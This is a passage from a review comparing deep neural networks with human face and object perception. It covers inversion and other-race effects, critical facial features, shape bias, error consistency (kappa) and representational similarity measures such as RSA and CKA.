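| 100–999 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.180 |

The gaps grew mainly because the networks improved a lot on upright faces of white adults and only slightly on those of everyone else. Scores for upside-down faces levelled off early. Children similarly improve on upright faces, while their performance on upside-down ones hardly changes.

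Guy and colleagues cite evidence against the possibility that the Asian photographs were simply harder to match. In earlier work, networks trained on Asian faces did worse on white ones, and in a study by Akbari and Dobs, training on both groups shrank the gap substantially.

Researchers disagree about whether object-trained networks lack the inversion effect. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports a face inversion effect in object-trained networks after some retraining, and only one of those networks showed a comparable effect for objects. A review by van Dyck and Gruber (2022), *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks*, lists weak inversion effects in networks trained to detect faces and in object-trained networks whose training photographs happened to include faces.

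Much of the disagreement may come from the difference in tasks. The 2024 experiments tested whether a network could tell faces from objects, while Dobs and colleagues tested whether it could tell one person from another. A network might well learn the usual upright layout of a face from people in the background of object photographs without learning to tell those people apart.

Networks can also be used to test an old idea about people, that the brain processes upside-down faces as if they were objects. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) took up this idea in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* because brain scans had not settled it. The brain's face and object regions influence each other, so activity in one may reflect activity in the other. According to van Dyck and Gruber, a network that had learned to identify both faces and objects misclassified upside-down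 faces as objects, and its internal representations of them were also object-like.

Face-trained networks also reproduce the Thatcher effect. Turning the eyes and mouth of a portrait upside down makes the face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole picture is upside down. Van Dyck and Gruber describe an experiment by Jacob and colleagues in which such edits changed a face-trained network's representation more for upright faces than for inverted ones. Object-trained networks did not show this difference.

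### Do the same facial features matter?

None of these effects reveals which features a network uses. For that, Abudarham and colleagues turned to their edited photographs, in which they had replaced either critical features, such as lip thickness and eye shape, or non-critical ones, such as the distance between the eyes. They compared a photograph of each of 25 people with four others:

- another photograph of the same person
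- that photograph with non-critical features replaced
- that photograph with critical features replaced
- a photograph of someone else

Faces with critical edits and faces with non-critical edits were equally far from the comparison photograph when measured pixel by pixel. In the face-trained network's last layer before the output, the faces with critical edits were much further from the photograph than those with non-critical edits. This difference was smaller in the object-trained network. Abudarham and colleagues also compared both networks with people's ratings of the same faces. Neither network matched the ratings exactly, but the face-trained one came far closer.

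The sensitivity built up gradually through the face-trained network and peaked near the end. In the early layers, the two networks represented faces in much the same way. When the experimenters retrained only the last layer of the object-trained network on faces, its matching accuracy rose from 69.8 to 83.3 per cent. Retraining the last two layers raised it to 95.7 per cent and made the network's representation statistically indistinguishable from that of the face-trained network.

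So most of what a network learns from sorting objects also helps it recognise faces. Learning faces seems to help less with recognising objects. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) found that networks trained on general object categories were a better starting point for learning fine distinctions than networks trained on faces.

Across the layers of the face-trained network, sensitivity to critical features correlated at 0.98 with accuracy at matching faces. This is weaker evidence of a link between the two than it seems, because each layer builds on the one before, and almost any two measures that improve steadily with depth will correlate strongly.

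Abudarham and colleagues propose that the network relies on information correlated with the critical features, but they don't claim that it contains units that measure lips or eyes. The edits replaced several features at once, including hair, so comparing the two kinds of edit can't show how much each feature contributed.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with theirs. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth in some photographs, and replaced the eyes or mouth in others with another person's. Changing the spacing altered the representations in two face-trained networks more than replacing the features did. Yet people mostly disregard the distance between the eyes when deciding who someone is.

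The size of the edits may explain part of the conflict. Moving both eyes can be a bigger change than swapping one mouth for a similar one, and Strehle and colleagues replaced fewer features at a time. A fair test would use edits that people find equally noticeable. Until someone runs that test, the claim that face-trained networks rely on the same critical features as people is well supported only for the edits that Abudarham and colleagues made.

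### Recognising a face from another angle

Abudarham and Yovel had suggested that people rely on critical features because those features look the same from different angles. If so, a network that is sensitive to them should also recognise a face when the head turns. Abudarham and colleagues tested this with photographs of 15 men. In the late layers of the face-trained network, two views of one man lay closer together than front views of two different men. The reverse was true in the object-trained network, so head angle counted for more than identity. Again, retraining the last two layers on faces removed most of the difference.

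An earlier version of the paper, by Abudarham and Yovel (2020), compared people and the networks on whether the men who looked alike from the front also looked alike when they turned their heads. The similarities held up well for people and even better for the face-trained network. Part of the network's advantage may be an artefact, because each participant saw only one angle. The human correlation therefore compared different groups of people, whose disagreements would have lowered it.

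### How much experience the network needs

Rosemblaum and colleagues varied the training to find out what produces this sensitivity. They tested 64 combinations of the number of people (2 to 1,000) and the number of photographs of each person (1 to 300). Networks trained on fewer than ten people never exceeded 75 per cent accuracy at matching new faces, however many photographs of each person they had, and neither did networks trained on fewer than five photographs per person, however many people there were.

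A plausible explanation is that photographs of many people help a network learn how faces differ, while several photographs of the same person help it learn what to ignore, such as lighting and expression. With a single photograph per person, it could succeed by memorising incidental details of that photograph. Once the training included 500 or 1,000 people, ten photographs of each were enough for the network to represent identity consistently across angles.

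Across the 64 training combinations, sensitivity to critical features rose with accuracy and accounted for 89 per cent of its variation, while sensitivity to non-critical features accounted for only 30 per cent. For recognition across angles, the figures were 86 and 21 per cent. The weak result for non-critical features shows that the networks weren't just becoming more sensitive to every edit, even though more training tends to improve many things at once.

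These networks needed training that was very different from a child's. Rosemblaum and colleagues cite head-camera recordings showing that babies in their first year mostly see about three people, in many different views. A network trained on so few people performed poorly. Children take years to reach adult accuracy and meet far more people in that time, but they also see faces move and learn names and voices with them. The networks learned from still photographs, each labelled with an identity.

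### Blocking parts of the face

In the experiment by Sadr and colleagues, people had more trouble recognising celebrities without eyebrows than without eyes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a network in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*. They trained it to name 512 people, which it did with 86.5 per cent accuracy, then blacked out parts of new photographs. Blocking the eyebrows lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, the eyes by 30, the mouth by 20 and the nose by about 15.

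The patch over the eyebrows was only half the size of the others. Patches of the same sizes in random positions lowered performance by 6 points on average, so the harm came mostly from hiding the facial features rather than from the black patches. The eyebrows were still the most important feature for networks trained on partly blocked faces and for networks with other designs.

Blurring gave a different order. At mild and moderate levels, blurring the eyebrows did less harm than blurring any other part. The network apparently needed the eyebrows to be present but didn't need their fine detail. That fits Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that eyebrows help people recognize faces because eyebrows remain visible at a distance.

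Zhang and colleagues also made attribution maps, which gave the eyebrows less weight than the eyes, nose or mouth, although removing the eyebrows did the most damage. Anyone who had looked only at the maps would have picked the wrong feature as the most important. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the network could make up for a missing eye or mouth by relying more on other parts, but couldn't do so for eyebrows.

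In one of the three datasets, blocking the eyes and mouth together lowered accuracy by 68 points, more than the 54.5 points from adding the drops for each alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of holistic processing, but a network that handled each part independently could produce the same result. Suppose the eyes alone identify a person 80 per cent of the time, and so does the mouth. If either is enough, accuracy with both visible is 96 per cent. Blocking one lowers it by 16 points, but blocking both lowers it by 96, far more than the 32 points from adding the separate drops. The composite task is a stricter test because the other half of the face interferes with a judgement that doesn't require it.

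The network still named the right person about 9 per cent of the time when the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth were all blocked, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. It was using something else in the photographs, perhaps the hair, the outline of the head, the skin or the background. People also use hair and outline, especially in blurred pictures, so the network may be partly doing what people do. Relying on the background would be different, but the experiment can't show which of these cues the network used.

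### Faces in objects

People often see faces in things such as power sockets, an effect called face pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, investigated what kind of training produces it. They trained five networks of the same design on different mixtures of four tasks: identifying people, detecting faces, sorting objects and detecting objects. None of the tasks involved identifying illusory faces.

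To find out which parts of an illusory face made a network classify it as a face, Gupta and Dobs covered different parts of the image and recorded how the classification changed. Only the network trained both to identify people and to sort objects relied most on the "eyes", as people do. In that network, 72 per cent of the pixels in the eye regions supported the answer "face", compared with 42 to 52 per cent in the other four.

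Gupta and Dobs also compared the networks with recordings of brain activity from 22 people who viewed real faces, illusory faces and similar objects without faces. The three networks that learned to sort objects matched the recordings best, with correlations peaking at 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two. Learning to identify people as well as sort objects made no difference. So the network that used the human "eyes" matched the recordings no better than one trained on objects alone, which did not use them.

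The order of processing also differed between the networks and the brain. The early layers of all five networks represented illusory faces as more similar to real faces than to objects. The brain recordings never clearly showed this, and from 130 milliseconds onwards they showed the opposite. Gupta and Dobs suggest that the early layers may correspond to an earlier moment in the brain. They also suspect that the brain's later activity depends on signals travelling back from later stages to earlier ones, which these networks lack.

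### Shape and surface

A face can be identified by its three-dimensional shape and by its surface properties, such as the colour of the skin and lips. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used computer-generated faces to vary the two separately. People looked at a target face and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The network's choice was the face whose representation was more similar to the target's.

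When all the faces looked straight ahead, people's choices followed shape in 70 per cent of trials and the network's in 60 per cent. When the two alternatives were turned to the side, the figures were 60 and 58 per cent. The strength of people's preference correlated with the network's at about 0.5, so they partly agreed on its strength as well as its overall direction, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

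A network that prefers shape may still be unable to recognise people by shape alone. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested networks on faces with no colour or texture. Networks tuned on ordinary photographs of faces had almost no success, while those tuned only on the textureless faces did well when texture was restored. Networks trained on emotions as well as identities relied less on texture, possibly because an expression changes the shape of a face more than its colouring.

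The two results are compatible. The faces in Strehle and Tong's experiment kept the shading and texture that Lee and colleagues removed, so the network could use them to compare shapes. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because photographs contain both shape and surface information.

### Getting to know a face

People recognize familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones, and some psychologists argue that this is because people have to learn almost every face from scratch. Blauch and colleagues tested this explanation on networks that were untrained, trained on objects or trained on faces. They measured how well each network matched photographs of certain strangers, trained it to name those people from other photographs, then measured its matching again.

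The face-trained networks already did well on strangers' faces, and they did better when their original training had included more people. Much of what they had learned about how faces vary must therefore apply to faces in general. Learning particular people then raised scores sharply, but only face-trained networks came close to perfect scores.

Blauch and colleagues found that, in the face-trained networks, that boost appeared only in the final output, which gives a probability for each known person. The network could get the boost by learning which representations belonged to whom, without changing the layers that represent a face's appearance.

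That agrees with the finding that people use the same critical features for familiar and unfamiliar faces. It also shows that a large advantage for familiar faces can arise without new visual features. It does not establish that people's advantage arises this way, because knowing someone usually includes knowing their voice, name and history, and the networks learned only a label.

### A shared effect without a shared mechanism

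A person and a network may both do worse on upside-down faces simply because they have had much more practice with upright ones. Most systems that learn from examples do best on images like those examples, whatever happens inside them. Finding the effect in a network is therefore good evidence that the task and the training images are enough to cause it, but weak evidence that the brain and the network work alike. Guy and colleagues describe their networks as a proof of principle and note that the procedure that adjusts a network's weights has no known counterpart in the brain.

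Quite different models have produced the same effects. *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) describes an earlier kind of model that showed the inversion, composite and other-race effects. If models that work differently all show an effect, we can't use that effect to tell which of them resembles the brain.

One rival explanation for the inversion effect has little to do with practice. In *The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*, Gahl, Yuan and colleagues trace the effect to the way the brain maps what the eyes see onto the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process it. A related conference abstract, *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, explains that when a face is turned over, some of its features drop off the top of this map and reappear at the bottom, which keeps the parts but changes their arrangement.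 It also reports that a standard convolutional network fails to reproduce the human effect because inversion disrupts the network too much. These are brief reports of early modelling work, but they show why the size of an effect matters as much as whether it occurs.

Comparing intermediate stages can also distinguish mechanisms. In monkeys, some brain areas respond similarly to a face turned left and the same face turned right, and later areas respond to identity from any angle. Abudarham and colleagues found that both properties appeared at the same layer of their network. They discuss a model by Yildirim and colleagues that estimates the three-dimensional shape and surface of a face from its image and does have the intermediate stage. That model also matched people better when faces had no texture, and in the hollow-face illusion, where the inside of a mask seems to bulge outwards.

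Van Dyck and Gruber quote critics who say that such networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology, which is hard to accept given the face experiments. Defenders reply that networks allow controlled experiments that nobody could run on people, such as training one network on faces and another only on cars. Dobs and colleagues ran almost this experiment. Their work helps explain why the inversion effect exists, though it couldn't show how the brain produces it.

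Two systems can also use the same features without sharing a mechanism. Any system that has to match different photographs of a person will benefit from features that stay the same between photographs, so the task alone could lead people and networks to the same ones. The results on critical features support the claim that people and networks share features, despite the conflicting evidence on spacing. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, argue that features are the right thing to compare. They used five networks to predict how similar people would find computer-generated faces to four of their colleagues or friends, then examined which properties of shape and texture the predictions depended on. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) points out that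 randomly chosen faces are often poor for telling models apart, because networks trained on different tasks can make indistinguishable predictions about them.

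## Object recognition under conflicting cues and damaged images

To test whether an observer recognises a cat by its outline or its fur, researchers can create images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another. They can also damage photographs and check whether people and models make mistakes on the same ones.

### Shape against texture

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known images in which shape and texture conflict, including a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. The set has 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, made from 160 pictures for shape and only 48 for texture, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

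Shape bias is the share of decisions that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. If a model names the shape's category on 150 images, the texture's on 450 and something else on 400, its shape bias is 150 ÷ 600, or 0.25. People score 0.96, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scores about 0.23. In 2019 this gap looked like a basic difference between how people and networks recognize objects.

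Later models fit that description less well. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 0.60 for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision-language model, and 0.87 for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify images, scored 0.99.

Many recent models also recognise shapes well when an image contains nothing else. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on solid black silhouettes. Of the 23 commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 21 named more silhouettes correctly than people did on average, although the people were at a disadvantage because they saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. The results show that these models can use an outline, but not whether they would follow it over a conflicting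 texture.

### Problems with the measure

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a model recognises either shapes or textures. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When they compressed several networks by storing the weights less and less precisely, the networks' accuracy fell but their shape preference on the 2019 images rose. On new images that Kim and colleagues had made, the same networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

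Many of the 2019 images are also hard to recognize. A keyboard covered in elephant skin, for example, no longer looks much like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in these images, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

The scoring also distorts the results, because researchers usually consider only a model's scores for the test's own categories. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". When Kim and colleagues let standard convolutional networks choose from all their categories, the networks named the shape on 4 per cent of the images and the texture on 21 per cent. The well-known preference for texture therefore comes from images that the networks mostly failed to recognise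 by either shape or texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment's design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer covers both the object and the background with the texture, which strengthens the texture signal for a network that collects evidence from the whole image. The textures also contain bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette.

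Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate images and records how highly a model ranks the correct category. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture preference, which means it favoured neither cue. But the test uses different categories for the two cues, with clocks and hourglasses for shape, and strawberries and brain coral for texture. It measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, so it can't overturn the finding that models tended to favour texture when the two conflicted.

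### Removing a cue

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict from how much it depends on each cue in ordinary recognition. A model might follow texture in a conflict and still recognize objects well in photographs without texture.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed or weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, then tested 20 people and a range of networks. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that each observer kept.

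| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. But their comparison between shape and texture is weak because, by their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which might reduce a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

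It is safer to compare observers on the same kind of damage. When texture was weak, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 per cent. So that network depended on texture more than people do, and on local shape far more than people do. Modern training reduced both differences without changing the network's design. CLIP came close to the human figures on every measure.

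The features a model relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images. The reliance on texture makes sense, since fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline.

Two observers can both keep 76 per cent of their accuracy and still fail on different photographs. Finding out whether they do requires comparing their responses image by image.

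### Counting shared errors

Error consistency measures how far two observers fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. Geirhos and Meding introduced it for comparing people with networks, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. A kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts.

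Suppose a person and a model each classify 1,000 images and get 90 per cent right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. A kappa of 0.4 requires an observed agreement of 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.892, which leaves 108 images on which only one of them is right. Because their accuracies are equal, the person is right on 54 of these and the model on the other 54.

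| Kappa | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 846 | 46 | 54 | 54 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who expected the model to fail only on images they found hard themselves would be wrong 90 times at a kappa of 0 and 54 times at a kappa of 0.4.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. At a kappa of 0.4, the model behaves as if it had copied the person's successes and failures on 400 of the 1,000 images.

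This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. Suppose the model improves to 98 per cent and all 20 of its remaining errors fall among the person's 100. It then never fails on an image the person gets right, but its kappa is only 0.31, lower than that of the less accurate model, which failed on 54 such images. A model that makes no errors always has a kappa of 0. Low error consistency in a very accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its failures would surprise anyone.

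### Blur and the case of Imagen

Most of the published scores come from the model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos and others released in 2021. It contains 17 sets of images in 16 categories. Some sets contain sketches, silhouettes or the conflicting images described above, and others contain photographs with noise, blur, low contrast or other damage. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise that limited further processing in the brain. The benchmark reports error consistency, shape bias and accuracy.

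In 2023, Imagen, a generative model, got the most human-like scores so far. Generative models learn to produce images, whereas ordinary classifiers only learn to label them. The researchers who tested Imagen suggested that this training, or the noise added to images during it, might explain the result. If so, the result would support the idea that the brain also recognises objects by modelling how images come about.

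Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes high spatial frequencies. They shrank or blurred the benchmark's images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which has no generative training, and did not retrain the model.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
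| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised the model's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31, with gains for every kind of damage. Most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested also improved. These results weaken the claim that generative training made Imagen human-like. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from that training, because Wolff and colleagues didn't run Imagen on full-size images in this experiment.

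Wolff and colleagues favour the explanation that the human eye is less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse shapes, especially at a brief glance. A filter based on earlier measurements of that sensitivity raised error consistency to 0.365, almost exactly as much as the best blur did. On this account, the model had been using detail that people could barely see in 200 milliseconds, and giving both similar information removed part of the mismatch.

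Some of the improvement may have come from blur lowering the model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, since a closer match in accuracy allows higher error consistency. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, for an imaginary observer with an accuracy of 0.67. That is higher than the 0.43 between people because an observer can agree with several people better than those people agree with one another. The limit is lower for more accurate observers and falls to 0 at perfect accuracy.

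The change in shape bias is also a reason to interpret that score cautiously. The model's score rose from 0.60 to a human-level 0.96 because the model lost access to much of the texture, not because it learned anything about shape.

### Why the gap looks real and the rankings don't

Klein and colleagues tested how much the benchmark's scores depend on which images it includes. They drew images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and then recalculated all the scores. They did this 10,000 times for people and 52 models.

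People agreed with one another more than the models agreed with people, and this result held under resampling. The ranges of plausible scores for neighbouring models overlapped so much that no model was clearly distinguishable from those ranked just above and below it. The overall ranking was more stable, and any two models kept their relative order about 94 per cent of the time. The benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a claim that one model is slightly more human-like than another usually has little support.

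The same problem affects Brain-Score, a popular website that ranks models by their resemblance to primate brains and behaviour. Klein and colleagues estimated that a vision transformer trained like CLIP ranked first on error consistency, but that any of the other nine models in the top ten could have ranked second.

Small samples are the main cause. Each condition in the benchmark had 160 to 640 images and usually four to six human observers. Even with 400 images, the uncertainty in a single comparison spans about 0.2, roughly as large as the gap between people and models. Averaging over many conditions helps establish that overall gap, but the differences between models are much smaller. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent.

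The size of the gap between human-human and human-model kappas is less certain than its existence, because kappa can reach higher values when two observers have similar accuracies. People have similar accuracies to one another, while models are often much more or less accurate than people.

### Measuring damage by how hard it is for people

An average over all the damaged images can also hide differences between mild and severe damage. There is no obvious way to compare the severity of blur and noise, so Xu and colleagues used human accuracy as the common scale. They transformed each accuracy *a* into ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values near 100 per cent. Then they calculated how far the average for each kind of damage fell below that for undamaged images, in units of the normal variation on undamaged images.

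On undamaged images, the transformed accuracies averaged 2.14, equivalent to about 89 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Damage that cut accuracy to 50 per cent, which transforms to 0, would score (0 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6. The scores fell into four groups: little or no damage, mild damage, severe damage, and damage so extreme that people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group from their comparison of models.

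The ranking of 31 models on human-like errors changed with difficulty. Under mild damage, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. Under severe damage, vision-language models and transformers were ahead, and convolutional networks came last. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of the last two, but its results support the order given here.) With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

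Xu and colleagues suggest that mildly damaged images still contain both shape and texture, so a network that relies on texture can make much the same errors as a person who relies on shape. Severe damage removes the fine detail and exposes the difference. But people may also use texture when an image is slightly degraded, in which case the match under mild damage would partly reflect shared features. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training, because the vision-language models learned from different and usually much larger collections of images.

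### Damage that models have never seen

Blur and noise have become weaker tests as models have learned from more of the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six kinds of damage that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another redraws it in short vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches cut from other images. Nineteen people and 58 models sorted the damaged images into 16 categories.

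The best model got 67.5 per cent right, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best person and 47.0 per cent for the average person. GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken, scored 54.1 per cent. On the mosaics, the best person beat every model, with 58 per cent. The models' lead was largest where something covered the object or where squares of the image had been lightened and darkened.

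At the highest level, the pasted patches hid about 92 per cent of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models still found the answer from bits of background. If so, their success here would be a sign that they use different features from people. Training one model on images with the same six kinds of damage raised its accuracy on the patched images from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent, so those images evidently still contained a lot of information that people weren't using.

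Error consistency between models and people was low, at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But only one person saw each damaged image, so the experiment couldn't measure how well people agree with one another, and they could agree much less than usual on images this strange. The most accurate models would also have scored low simply because they made fewer errors than people.

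### Silhouettes and grouping

Athreya and Malladi's test included newer models and a human ceiling. It covered Gestalt grouping, the way people organise what they see into wholes, such as by treating dots of the same colour as one set. One of its four tasks used the silhouettes. In the other three, models picked the odd colour out of three, picked the odd object out of three, and counted the colours in a scatterplot.

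Thirty-four of the 45 models named silhouettes more accurately than the ten people whose earlier answers served as the reference. Only four of those 34 also matched people's errors at least as closely as people matched one another's, which was a kappa of 0.489. All four were commercial models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest kappa at 0.589. Two later versions of Claude Opus were slightly more accurate but had kappas of only 0.329 and 0.389.

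That drop supports only limited conclusions, because the test used 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 images that Klein and colleagues recommend, and kappas between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The results do establish that a model can be more accurate than people and still reach the human level of error consistency, at least on silhouettes.

How well a model matched people on one task was also a poor guide to how well it matched them on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people's choice of the odd object only 40 per cent of the time, barely above the 39 per cent it could have scored by always picking the same position. The best model on that task, GPT-5.5, reached 56 per cent, while people's majority choices were 86 per cent consistent when researchers repeated the test.

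### From shared errors to shared features

Some images are hard for everyone, so people and networks can make the same error while relying on different features. If fog hides most of a cow, a person looking for its horns and a network looking for the pattern of its hide will both miss it.

Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it calculates chance agreement from overall accuracy, as if all the images were equally hard. Suppose another set of 1,000 images has 800 clear ones and 200 so badly damaged that each observer gets a random half of them right. Both observers again score 90 per cent. They agree on all the clear images and, by luck, on about 100 of the damaged ones. Observed agreement is 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. That is as high as the average between people on model-vs-human, even though the observers' errors overlap only because both have trouble with the same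 damaged images.

Wrong answers can provide better evidence of whether people and models use the same features. If a person and a model both mistake a blurred bear for a dog, something in the picture probably misled them both. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on wrong answers separately from agreement on which images were hard to recognise. With low-contrast images, people largely failed to recognise the same ones but gave different wrong answers. Under mild damage, several models matched a person's wrong answer almost as often as another person did. That suggests some overlap in features, although two systems could still arrive at "dog" from different parts of the picture.

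A low kappa between a model and people is easier to interpret if their accuracies are similar and people agree well with one another. Even then, the cause could be a difference in the detail they receive, the time they have or the features they use. To identify the cause, experimenters have to change one of these and check whether the errors become more similar. Blurring OpenCLIP's input tested the role of fine detail in this way, so the result is more informative about features than the model's original score of 0.28.

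## Measuring whether two systems find the same images alike

Counting shared errors compares only the answers that people and models give. Two systems could name every animal correctly while one represents lions as similar to tigers and the other as similar to haystacks. Measures of representational alignment are meant to detect this difference. Researchers mostly use four, and each leaves out something different.

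### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how alike two systems find the same pairs of images. Suppose someone looks at four faces, A to D, and ranks the six possible pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6). An experimenter feeds the same faces to a network, records one layer's activity for each face as a list of numbers, and ranks the six distances between the lists from smallest to largest.

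| Pair | Person's rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B and D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and D | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B and C | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation turns the two columns of ranks into one score. With *n* pairs and no ties, the score is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*). Here that comes to 1 − 24 ÷ 210, or 0.89.

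Four faces are too few for a score of 0.89 to establish much. Each face appears in three of the six pairs, so the pairs aren't independent evidence. Researchers therefore shuffle the labels on the images and count how often the shuffled version matches as well as the real one. Four faces can be in only 24 orders, so shuffling would produce even a perfect match at least 1 time in 24. Larger sets soon solve this problem, since ten images make 45 pairs and 707 make almost 250,000.

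Because this version of RSA uses ranks, it ignores how much more alike one pair of images is than another. It also gives every unit in the layer the same weight. It can give a high score to networks that rely on different features, as in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables too, but fills them with products instead of distances:

1. For each unit, subtract its average activity over all the images.
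2. For each pair of images, multiply the two activities of every unit and add up the products. This gives a table *K* for one system and a table *L* for the other.
3. Multiply each entry of *K* by the matching entry of *L*, add up the results, and divide by the value that would result if the tables were identical apart from scale.

As a formula, with *i* and *j* running over all the images:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

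A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) explain in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA if it includes a similar centring step. The CKA score doesn't depend on which units carry which information. It stays the same if the units are swapped around, or if rotating the activity spreads each unit's information over many others.

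### Predicting a brain, and picking the odd one out

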